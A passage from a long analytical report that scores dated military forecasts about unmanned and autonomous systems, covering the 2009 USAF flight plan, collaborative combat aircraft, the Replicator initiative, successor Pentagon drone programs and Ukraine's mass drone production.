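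The claim of consensus in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* is weaker than an official forecast. The note names no survey or expert to support this claim, and its preface states that the note does not describe a position of consensus. Shields, in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, explains that the ministry's staff review such notes less rigorously than formal doctrine so that they can publish them quickly. The ministry has since withdrawn the note and replaced it with a newer publication.

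There was probably no such consensus, at least among people who studied the question. In January 2011, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed participants at a conference on machine intelligence. The median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. The estimates that the British paper called outliers may have been closer to the mainstream.

The British range has nonetheless held up better than the survey. By late 2026 the leading AI systems can take a goal in plain language, break it into steps and work on it for hours on their own. They write most of the software at the companies that build them, and have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Most people in 2011 would have called that artificial intelligence. The British paper also predicted that the civilian sector would make the early breakthroughs,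 probably by 2020, and it did. The paper's example was Japanese research on care for the elderly, but the advances came mostly from universities and internet companies working on images, games and language.

Under the scoring rule, the claim is still too vague because its source does not define artificial intelligence. The source does define an autonomous system, as one that understands "higher level intent" and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. It adds that such a system must understand its situation as well as a person would. Today's models come close to this when they work with text or code. No armed force has shown that a model can understand a battlefield well enough to decide whether an attack is lawful when sensor data is incomplete and an enemy is trying to deceive it.

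The British definition also makes it hard to recognize success. Under it, a system is merely automated if someone can show that it follows a set of rules and falls short of human understanding, and its output should be predictable. A modern neural network follows fixed arithmetic, but its designers cannot reliably predict its answers from that arithmetic, so it doesn't fit the definition of an automated system. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on its level of understanding, and the definition gives no test for that.

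## The Air Force's 2009 flight plan and the unmanned wingman

While the Pentagon's civilian staff tried to predict when machines would be able to think like a pilot, the Air Force worked out what jobs to give them. In May 2009 it issued a plan that ran to 2047, the service's hundredth year. The Air Force expected one pilot to control several drones, unmanned wingmen to fly beside crewed fighters, and one modular aircraft to replace both the Predator and the Reaper. It expected aircraft to attack targets automatically in the last decades of the plan. As of December 2026, the wingman is the closest of these to regular service.

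### What the planners promised

The Secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff approved the plan on 23 June 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes itself as "an actionable plan" and states that the service will carry out the actions in it. Three pages later, it adds that those actions depend on funding.

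The 2009 flight plan also listed ten assumptions, including that industry would deliver the technology in time (the eighth) and that the Air Force could afford the milestones (the tenth). Most of the claims with dates in earlier plans had failed because of late technology and lack of funding, so the 2009 dates assumed that the two main risks would not occur.

The dates came partly from the age of the existing fleet. The planners combined the scheduled retirement dates of crewed aircraft with their estimates of when technology would be ready. The retirement dates show when the Air Force might have a reason to buy a drone, but they are not evidence that the drone will work by then.

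The table scores the main claims. US fiscal years begin in October, so "fiscal 2015–25" ended in September 2025.

| Claim | Kind | Window | What the Air Force had by December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved controls that let one pilot run up to four Predators or Reapers | Goal | By the end of fiscal 2010 | An early version from 2006, later out of use; new trials since 2019 | Demonstrated only, at least 16 years late |
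| Reapers replace all Predators | Schedule | Fiscal 2016 | The last Predators retired in March 2018 | Late, by about a year and a half |
| A modular medium-sized drone to follow the Reaper | Goal | By 2020 | Nothing | Not fielded, at least 6 years late |
| Unmanned wingmen for crewed aircraft | Forecast | Fiscal 2015–25 | Test aircraft, and the first ones off the production lines | Demonstrated only, at least 1 year late |
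| Swarms and automatic attack on targets | Forecast | Fiscal 2025–47 | Nothing in regular use | Window still open |

Of the plan's claims, the move to an all-Reaper fleet came closest to its scheduled date, and the Air Force was already buying that aircraft. The Predator was retired on 9 March 2018, according to Cannady's *AF DCGS says goodbye to an old friend*.

The plan lasted less than five years. In February 2014 the Air Force replaced it with *RPA Vector* (RPA means remotely piloted aircraft), which moved several of the plan's dates back.

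### One pilot, four aircraft

The Air Force wanted one pilot to control several drones because drones need a lot of pilots. Colonel Eric Mathewson, who ran the service's task force for unmanned aircraft, showed the arithmetic at the plan's public launch in July 2009. In his slides, Mathewson (2009), in *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, assumed 50 Reapers over their targets around the clock. Each of these patrols took ten pilots working in shifts, and another 70 pilots flew aircraft to and from the target areas, which made 570. If one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, 250 pilots would be enough by 2012. If software also ran half the patrols by itself, at some undated later time, 150 would do. (That would save 74 percent of the pilots. The slide has 64 percent, apparently by mistake.)

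The written plan was more modest. It forecast up to 40 percent fewer operators for transit flights and limited the method to what the planners called benign operations. One pilot would manage several aircraft, each with its own sensor operator to aim the cameras.

This promise looked safe because the Air Force was already doing what it had promised. A system called Multi-Aircraft Control became operational in March 2006 and flew its first combat sortie over Iraq, according to *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006), a report from the base where crews were training on it. A pilot could attack with one Predator while three others circled near stationary targets.

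In December 2023 a special operations squadron in New Mexico flew several Reapers from one control point, and AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, described the flight as the first attempt of its kind. Whoever wrote that either did not know about the 2006 system or meant something narrower. That system had dropped out of normal use. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls one aircraft per crew the "historical standard" and lists several Reapers per crew as the second of five phases in the command's plans.

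The 2014 document helps to explain what went wrong. The U.S. Air Force by then thought that one crew could control several aircraft in the near term only under these conditions:

- The aircraft had a high level of autonomy.
- Nobody was firing weapons.
- The airspace was undefended.
- The targets could not move.
- The crew did not have to watch the activities of people connected with a target.

Most Reaper missions in Iraq and Afghanistan failed to meet at least one of these conditions, since the usual job was to follow people. A quiet patrol can also become busy without warning. When a truck drives off or troops call for help, the pilot has to concentrate on one aircraft, and someone else has to take over the other three. If a spare pilot must be on standby to do this, much of the saving in pilots is lost.

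Work on letting one pilot control several drones has continued. *Upgraded ISR Capabilities for MQ-9 UAVs Demonstrated* (Ball, 2019) reports that in 2019 General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, flew a system that lets one pilot control several Reapers during surveillance and transit. The company was demonstrating its own product. Army Recognition's *US special forces to modify MQ-9 Reaper to launch drone swarms* says the special operations command is still developing a way for one operator to control several drones.

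The scoring rule has no outcome for a capability that a force fields and then abandons. "Demonstrated only" is the closest fit, because the plan promised an improved version and no unit uses one regularly.

### The aircraft that was to follow the Reaper

The planners wanted a single medium-sized airframe, the MQ-M, that could take different equipment for different jobs. The first version, due by 2020, would do surveillance, jamming and strikes. A second would attack air defenses, refuel in flight and evacuate the wounded, and a third would fight enemy aircraft and help defend against missiles.

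The Air Force planned to reach the modular fleet through the MQ-X, a successor to the Reaper that it was already studying. Mathewson presented the MQ-X as the "test bed" for the fleet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-X To Be “Test Bed” for Modular UAV Fleet*. The planners first meant to field it quickly, as an aircraft much like the Reaper. When the studies ran late, they reasoned that a later aircraft could include more of the MQ-M's features. Each delay therefore gave them a reason to add requirements, and more requirements make an aircraft harder to finish. People outside the service took the fielding date as settled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) reported that the Air Force planned to field a replacement by 2020.

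The Air Force dropped the MQ-X in February 2012. Lieutenant General Larry James, the service's intelligence chief, told a conference that the Air Force saw no need for it and could upgrade the Reaper to meet future requirements, according to *USAF says adios to MQ-X* (2012). Air & Space Forces Magazine described the MQ-X as a stealthy aircraft for defended airspace, and reported that James preferred to wait to see what the Navy did with its carrier-based strike drone. In 2016, the Navy turned that drone into a tanker.

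In 2014 the Air Force expected the next-generation aircraft around 2030. The date had moved back ten years in less than five.

### The Reaper losses over Iran

James's judgment held as long as the Reaper flew where nobody could shoot it down. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, and by 13 August the United States had lost 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the fleet, according to Washington Post figures in DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper after* (2026). A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million depending on its equipment, so the losses came to between about $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion.

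The Air Force first responded by repairing damaged Reapers and buying whatever airframes it could find, according to a statement published by Spangdahlem Air Base. Its longer-term answer is the Massed Modular Aircraft, which it began in July 2026 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies. The two organizations asked industry for a drone that could carry at least 2,800 pounds for 8,000 nautical miles.

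This approach is almost the opposite of the MQ-X's. The Air Force is giving up some performance and protection to keep the price to about $10 million, so that it can afford to lose the aircraft. That price excludes sensors and weapons, so the price gap with the Reaper is smaller than it looks. The drone does share one feature with the 2009 plan, a modular design with government-owned standards that let the Air Force change equipment and software later.

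This time the planned dates have been getting earlier. The first request to industry called for 20 operational drones by fiscal 2031. In early September Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the service's modernization chief, spoke of at least 180 drones and said that Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, wanted them sooner. Less than two weeks later Meink announced plans to field 100 by 2029 and 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

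That leaves about three years between a first request to industry and 100 aircraft in service. The Navy's MQ-25 tanker will have taken about 11 years from contract to first use. The new drone should be easier, because the Air Force wants mature technology and a simple turboprop engine, and a war has given it a motive it lacked with the MQ-X. Even so, 2029 looks optimistic for an aircraft that has not flown.

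### From the loyal wingman to a real program

The U.S. Air Force defined a "loyal wingman" in 2009 as an unmanned aircraft that accompanies a crewed one. It would scout, bomb, attack air defenses, fight enemy aircraft, direct tiny drones, and carry extra weapons for the crewed aircraft to use, and it had to be able to defend itself. The Air Force planned it for fiscal 2015–25, and Mathewson's slides paired the F-22 and F-35 fighters with the MQ-X.

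When the MQ-X ended, the Air Force had defined the unmanned wingman but had no aircraft for the role. In the 2014 document, the Air Force repeated the definition almost word for word and expected wingmen to work fully with crewed aircraft in 15 to 20 years, between 2029 and 2034.

The Air Force's research laboratory kept testing the idea in small experiments. In 2015 and 2017 it and Lockheed Martin ran tests in which software flew an F-16 as a stand-in for a drone. In the first test the F-16 kept formation with a lead aircraft and then carried out a ground attack by itself. In the second it had to react to changing threats during a strike mission. In 2016 the laboratory hired Kratos to build a cheap jet drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, which first flew in March 2019. Also in 2019, the laboratory started Skyborg, a project to build one piece of autonomy software for several kinds of drone. It hoped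 for an early operational version by the end of 2023. The software flew in April 2021, but no unit had received it by the end of 2023.

Frank Kendall, who became Secretary of the Air Force in July 2021, made the wingman a major program under the name collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. He argued that the Air Force had too few fighters for a war with China and could not afford many more at F-35 prices, while a drone at a third of the price could add missiles and sensors to every formation. In March 2023 he gave planners a figure of 1,000 drones, assuming two for each of 200 next-generation fighters and 300 F-35s.

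### The FQ-42A and the FQ-44A

In January 2024 five companies were working on designs, and in April the Air Force chose two to build prototypes. General Atomics based its aircraft on the XQ-67A, an experimental drone it had built for the research laboratory. Anduril, a defense company founded in 2017, offered the Fury, which came from a smaller firm it had bought. That firm had designed the aircraft to play the enemy in fighter pilots' training.

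In March 2025 the Air Force named its two prototype unmanned wingmen YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for unmanned, and the service had never given an unmanned aircraft a fighter designation. The General Atomics aircraft first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's on 31 October. Anduril took longer because it wanted its aircraft to make its first flight with nobody steering. An operator started the takeoff and the landing with a button.

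By September 2026 both General Atomics and Anduril had aircraft coming off their production lines. Meink announced that the General Atomics model would be called the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's the FQ-44A Fury. An experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is testing the aircraft and working out how squadrons should use them. Because the unit is experimental, its aircraft do not count as fielded.

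### What the software does and what the pilot keeps

The aircraft carry two layers of software. Flight software from the manufacturer keeps the aircraft stable, follows a route, and takes off and lands. Mission autonomy software carries out orders, such as searching an area ahead of the formation. It determines where to fly and how to use the sensors, and coordinates with the other aircraft.

The Air Force bought the mission software separately, from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. In 2021, Shield AI had acquired Heron Systems, whose AI had beaten an F-16 pilot in DARPA's simulated dogfights. Both companies must follow a government-owned standard, which should let the service replace one company's software with another's without redesigning the aircraft. The Air Force was testing the software on the prototypes by February 2026.

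The pilot of the crewed fighter assigns tasks to the wingman but does not steer it. The Air Force made this distinction in 2014, when it explained that "controlling" a wingman meant "control of tasking the aircraft". Air Force officials say the decision to fire also stays with a person. Pentagon policy is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person approves each shot.

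A fighter pilot has far less attention to spare than a Reaper pilot in a ground station, but the wingman could still succeed where control of several Reapers failed if it steers itself. In an October 2025 test over Nevada, an F-22 pilot directed a General Atomics MQ-20 drone with a tablet in the cockpit. The test showed that the link and the display work, but it involved only one drone and no enemy, so it is weak evidence about how many wingmen a pilot can manage in combat.

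### How the numbers changed

| Announced | By | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Kendall | 1,000, as a planning assumption | None |
| 2024 | Air Force officials | 100 to 150 in the first batch | Before 2030 |
| May 2025 | General David Allvin, chief of staff | More than 1,000 in all | None |
| September 2026 | Meink | At least 500 | 2032 |

Meink's figure is half of Kendall's, but it is more than three times the size of the first batch and is the first large number with a date. The budget is still well below what that would require. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to begin buying the aircraft in fiscal 2027, DefenseScoop reports. At the planned price of about $30 million each, that would pay for 33. To have 500 by the end of 2032, the service needs to receive an average of more than 80 a year from 2027. Officials say the aircraft are costing less than planned, but the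 yearly budget would still have to grow a great deal.

### Was the 2009 forecast right?

There is a strong case that the 2009 flight plan's forecast of an unmanned wingman was right but late. The tasks and partner aircraft it described match those of the new drones, including the FQ-42A. The Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first fighter to work with the drones and plans to use them with the F-35 as well. Meink said in September that they would fly "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today".

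A skeptic could object that only the "wingman" label carried over. The 2009 wingman was to be one use of a modular airframe meant to do nearly everything, and it had to survive by itself. The FQ-42A and FQ-44A are specialized jets, and the Air Force wants them partly because it can afford to lose some. They also descend from the research laboratory's cheap drones and Anduril's training aircraft rather than from the MQ-X.

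The Air Force did not follow its plan, so these differences matter for judging it as a plan. They matter less for judging the forecast, which was about what would fly beside crewed fighters, regardless of who built it or why. The forecast should therefore count as late once a combat squadron has the aircraft. If that happens in 2029, it will be four years late, a short delay compared with the other missed dates for combat drones.

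The planners deserve limited credit for this, however, because their definition covered half a dozen jobs without specifying how much the aircraft would decide for itself, so many different drones would have met it. The 2014 estimate of 2029 to 2034 may prove the accurate one, although it dates from a time when the Air Force had just canceled the MQ-X and had no wingman program.

### Aircraft that attack by themselves

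The last phase of the 2009 plan, from fiscal 2025 to 2047, is the hardest to judge. The planners expected AI that could make complex combat decisions, with people "on the loop", watching the machine and able to overrule it. They made this conditional on political and military leaders first settling whether a machine should make lethal decisions at all, who would answer for its mistakes, and what limits it should have.

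The planners also saw that target recognition software in 2009 mostly compared sensor data with stored templates of military equipment, a method an enemy could learn to defeat. They concluded that future systems would have to learn. This explained the difficulty better than the processor trends in the 2005 roadmap did, and neural networks have since made learned recognition normal.

The date is much less informative. The window is 22 years wide and does not close until September 2047, and the planners were inconsistent about what belonged in it. They called swarming, in which one operator watches a group of partly autonomous drones, a "near-term concept", yet their chart put it in the final phase. In 2014 the Air Force again called swarming near-term, in almost the same words.

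## Replicator: a two-year promise of thousands of autonomous systems

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, promised that a plan called Replicator would give American forces thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. That delivery window was six months wide, compared with 22 years for the last window in the Air Force's 2009 plan. By the deadline, units had received only hundreds of drones. The shortfall suggests that official dates don't go wrong mainly because they lie far in the future.

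### What Hicks promised

*DOD's Replicator Program* (Greenwalt, 2023), testimony to a House subcommittee, quotes Hicks as saying the Pentagon would "field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains". Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Hicks allowed 18 to 24 months, which put the deadline between the end of February and the end of August 2025.

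To keep the promise, the Pentagon had to issue at least 2,000 cheap autonomous systems to operational units, since "multiple thousands" can't mean fewer. The systems had to cover at least two domains, such as air and sea. Hicks said "field", so the Pentagon could not defend a miss by saying that the technology was available, as it had with the 2005 roadmap.

Hicks also promised that the Pentagon would learn to buy such weapons faster, according to Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. This second promise has no numerical target and is too vague to score. Supporters of Replicator now call it the more important of the two. Hicks emphasized it from the start, so they didn't invent it afterward.

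The scoring rule classifies the first promise as a goal, and it had less backing than a schedule would. In early September 2023, Hicks said that Replicator was "not a new program of record" and that she would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). She planned to speed up existing programs. Her examples were much more ambitious than that method suggests, and included solar-powered sensor pods at sea, robot supply fleets on land, and satellites that the Pentagon would launch scores at a time.

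### What units had received by August 2025

Deliveries began in May 2024. Hicks confirmed them without giving the types, numbers or recipients, as Flying's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries* noted. The exact number is still secret, so there is no public breakdown by type. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists the systems that officials have confirmed or reporters have identified, and former officials have named some of the recipients.

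| System | Maker | What it does | Known recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Circles, then dives onto a target and explodes | An Army brigade |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Much the same | The Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small reconnaissance helicopter | The same Army brigade |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Small reconnaissance drone with four rotors | The same Army brigade |
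| Dive-LD (reported) | Anduril | Underwater drone | Not public |
| DroneHunter F700 (reported) | Fortem Technologies | Intercepts other drones | Not public |
| Unmanned boats | Several companies | Patrol and attack at sea | The Navy, which was still testing boats of this kind in 2025 |

The list has no ground vehicles and no satellites.

T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator until early summer 2025, gave the best public account of the total a week before the deadline. In Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a panel transcript, Allen said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" and that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line. He considered the result "mission accomplished".

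Other officials were just as positive. That June, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth testified that Replicator had "made enormous strides" toward fielding multiple thousands of systems, according to Responsible Statecraft. Outside observers called the result a miss. The two sides mostly agree on the number of drones but disagree about whether drones on order count. They don't count, because the promise was to "field" them.

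The outside counts are less independent than they look. The Congressional Research Service attributes its figure of "only hundreds" to one former defense official, and the event it cites is the panel where Allen spoke. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) had reported the same from several current and former officials, which supports the figure. But Allen had left some weeks before the deadline, so the number at the end of August may have been higher. The Pentagon has declined to give the figure that would settle the matter.

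The scoring rule has no category for partial delivery. The promise was mainly about the number of systems, so on the public evidence the claim scores as "not fielded" and is at least 15 months late. "Demonstrated only" would be wrong because a brigade was already using some of the machines.

A generous judge could call Replicator late rather than failed. On 3 December 2025, the US command for the Middle East announced that it had deployed the military's first squadron of one-way attack drones (Seapower, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). During 2026 the Pentagon sent that command more than 1,300 such drones and more than 100 unmanned boats and submarines (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). With the hundreds from 2025, the total may have passed 2,000. More than 24,000 of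 the 25,000 systems in the headlines were defenses against drones, so they don't count toward this total.

### Why the numbers fell short

Part of the shortfall came from how the Pentagon chose the systems. At the Brookings event, Aditi Kumar, then deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that ran Replicator, described two kinds of purchase. Some were products ready to scale, such as the Switchblade, which she recalled the factory making in single digits. Others were new designs, often from young companies, that might not work or might not reach volume in two years. Kumar said the team knew that buying new designs would take resources from the numerical target, but did so because the country needed more drone makers. This was a sensible way to build an industry, but it made the target harder to reach on time.

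Allen conceded that the team "probably didn't select the perfect systems". The brigade commander who praised the drones also brought his staff, who spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the chosen systems can cope with the distances and weather of the western Pacific. That is a fair question for a program meant to counter China, because the Switchblade 600 flies about 40 km and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. Someone would have to carry the weapon most of the way across before launching it.

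Manufacturing capacity was another limit. Robertson reports that American companies made few military drones largely because the Pentagon was a picky customer, and that the wait between contract and delivery often exceeds ten years. The problem outlasted Replicator. In October 2025 the Army was converting its arsenals to make 10,000 small drones a month but lacked the machinery for some parts, including the brushless motors, according to *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025). The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that Ukraine was already using as many as 10,000 a month.

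Replicator's funding was small for its goal. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other fiscal 2023 programs, secured another $200 million for fiscal 2024 despite what Hicks had said, and requested $500 million for 2025. The full $1 billion would have covered 3,000 systems at an average of about $330,000 each, but some of it went to software. Allen thought the land forces alone needed about ten times what Replicator delivered.

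In October 2023, seven weeks after the announcement, Bill Greenwalt told the House subcommittee that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting timelines like Replicator's, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budget rules. His forecast was better than the official one. As far as public accounts show, the drones that arrived were mostly products that companies could already make.

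### How autonomous the drones were

The Pentagon promised autonomous systems, but most of the drones that reached units were only partly autonomous. A Switchblade 600 flies itself to an area and can follow a moving target, but a soldier watches its video, picks the target and can call off the attack. The two reconnaissance drones fly planned routes and send pictures back. These capabilities fall in the lower half of the Pentagon's old ten-level autonomy scale, below the levels at which machines coordinate with each other.

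Replicator's managers hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and control because, as Kumar put it, thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who could not direct them together. The software was the hardest part. Asia Times reported problems coordinating drones from different manufacturers, as well as boats whose rudders failed and systems that misidentified objects. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still thought that swarming would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

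The most autonomous products were also the least ready. Dawn reported that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of small unmanned boats a month. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) reports that in Navy tests of boats from BlackSea and another company, Saronic, software faults led to a collision between drones and capsized a support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Kumar rightly defended such accidents as a normal part of testing, but boats still at that stage have not been fielded.

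### The size of the miss

The Pentagon's 2005 chart forecast unmanned aircraft for four weapon missions by dates that have now passed, and no American unit has one for any of them. Replicator delivered the kind of system it promised, but in the hundreds instead of the thousands. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, that is 10 to 45 percent of 2,000, the smallest number that would have met the promise. Replicator is a little over a year late so far, while several of the older forecasts are more than a decade late.

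Measuring the delay against how far ahead the official was looking changes the comparison. For the 2005 claims, the table counts that period from the roadmap's publication to the end of the window.

| Claim | Years ahead | Slip in years | Slip as a share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned maritime patrol | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Unmanned refueling | 15 | 9, if the tanker arrives in 2029 | 60% |
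| Replicator's thousands | 2 | At least 1.25 | More than 60% |
| Unmanned attack on air defenses | 5 | At least 16 | More than 300% |

By this measure, Replicator did no better than the two 2005 forecasts that were merely late. Its short horizon limited the delay in years, but the officials were not noticeably more punctual relative to the time they had allowed.

Besides working to a shorter horizon, Hicks picked machines that companies were already selling or close to selling, much as commanders in Iraq had done with bomb-disposal robots, while the 2005 staff were predicting dates for aircraft that nobody had built. A two-year promise to field an unmanned bomber would have failed completely. She also treated the program's success as a test of her own leadership, and officials told Robertson that it was on schedule largely because of her. She left office in January 2025, seven months before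 the deadline, which may have slowed the program.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

By November 2025 the Pentagon had moved all of Replicator to a new office under US Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to a Pentagon statement published by The Washington Times (2025). Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, described the group as a "pathfinder" that tests drones and control software with companies, while the military services run many of the programs.

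DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). These figures overstate the increase because the 2027 request, according to Task & Purpose, combines buying, training and upkeep for all unmanned efforts across the department. A closer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), which makes the increase about fourfold.

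Congress may not provide it. The administration put $53.6 billion of the request into a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and left only $1 billion in the ordinary budget. The House's defense spending bill, released in June, contains that $1 billion (Breaking Defense, 2026). By September the reconciliation bill seemed increasingly unlikely to pass. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, told a conference that he didn't know whether he would get the full amount and that without "something" the group would lose momentum (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026).

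Marks also described an exercise in Alabama where special forces were operating six to eight different drone systems, each requiring a different skill. He wanted to pick one or two. A year after Replicator's deadline, making different companies' drones work together was still a problem.

### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon now makes its larger drone purchases through the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small, cheap drones that fly into their targets and explode. It aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones, and the Pentagon orders from the winners.

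The first round, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. The second was at Fort Carson in Colorado in late summer 2026, and the Pentagon announced the results that September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 designs from 19 companies. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range category, and Neros won the close-quarters combat category. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers.

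Officials reported that all 11 designs in the long-range test reached 15 km, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10 km. This is probably real progress, but the second round had a separate long-range category, so the two groups may not be comparable.

The 90,000 drones ordered or planned come to 45 percent of the goal. The rest would have to come from a round for reusable "bomber" drones, planned for October 2026, and from two more Gauntlets. The third Gauntlet should start around early 2027, and the last about six months after it ends. The Pentagon will miss the goal if "by 2027" means before that year begins. If it means by the end of 2027, the last orders would come only a few months before the deadline, and delivery would take longer.

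Hicks had asked for autonomous systems, but this target counts drones whether or not they are autonomous. Vector, one of the winners, sells its attack drone as a kit with a remote control and a holder for the explosive (Terrill, 2026, *Vector introduces ready-to-go one-way attack drone*). That is only one product, but the Pentagon could reach 200,000 with drones that a person steers all the way. Congress's one-third goal in 2000 similarly allowed remotely controlled vehicles.

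### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026 Hegseth put unmanned programs under a single manager who reports directly to him (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had gone further the month before, proposing a command for robotic warfare under a four-star general in its version of the annual defense bill (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

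Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command is to both buy drones and lead their use in war, two jobs the Pentagon normally gives to separate organizations. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). On 30 November the team's leaders set the command's first deadlines in a one-page memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

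These are the dated targets that followed from Replicator, with their standing in early December 2026:

| Target | Due | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of cheap autonomous systems in units | August 2025 | Not fielded in that number, at least 15 months late |
| Guidance to the forces on the new command, with career paths for robotics specialists | 4 December 2026 | Too recent to score |
| Talks with Congress on the command's powers | 31 December 2026 | Open |
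| Nomination of a commander | 7 January 2027 | Open |
| Command begins operating | 1 October 2027 | Open |
| More than 200,000 small drones bought | "By 2027" | Open, with about 90,000 ordered or planned |
| Probably the world's largest fleet of unmanned surface vessels (Allen's forecast for the Navy) | Late 2020s | Open |

The Pentagon is most likely to meet the dates up to January, which it controls. A new combatant command needs a law, but West and Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act, so an organization with the planned name could open on 1 October 2027 either way. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that its starting money is supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill. Opening a headquarters would be weak evidence that units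 had more autonomous weapons, since the memo's October target is for the command's own readiness and sets no number of drones.

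## Military AI that arrived outside the roadmaps: drones in Ukraine and Project Maven

No American roadmap had scheduled Ukraine's mass production of drones or the US military's adoption of software that finds targets in drone video and satellite images. Ukraine was building about 4 million cheap drones in a single year, while the Pentagon struggled to issue 2,000 to its own units by August 2025. By 2026, all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, were using the targeting software.

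The scoring rule applies only to dated claims, and there are few here. The exception is Russia's 2014 target of 30 percent robots by 2025.

### Millions of small drones

The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small four-rotor aircraft that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's picture and flies the drone into the target. Most of these drones cost a few hundred dollars, because builders use motors, cameras and control boards that Chinese factories make for hobbyists.

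| Year | Drones of all kinds built in Ukraine | FPV drones delivered to Ukraine's forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | No figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | About 1.2 million |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | No figure |

The totals in the middle column come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025), Defense Minister Denys Shmyhal gave the 3 million figure in December 2025 and said it was nearly 2.5 times the previous year's, which implies the 1.2 million for 2024. Russia builds on a similar scale. President Vladimir Putin said his troops received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and still did not have enough FPV drones.

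These wartime figures come from governments with reason to impress, and they do not fully agree. OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, cited an estimate that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. A hundred brigades using 500 each would use 50,000 a month, but 3 million a year is 250,000 a month. Specialized drone units use many of the rest, and the brigade estimate may have been out of date. Even the lower number far exceeds anything in an American plan.

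Figures for both sides suggest that drones do most of the killing. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief puts their share of destroyed weapons and equipment at up to 70 percent, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026). *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that unmanned systems carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions. The three figures measure different things, and a fire mission does not always hit its target.

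### When the radio link fails

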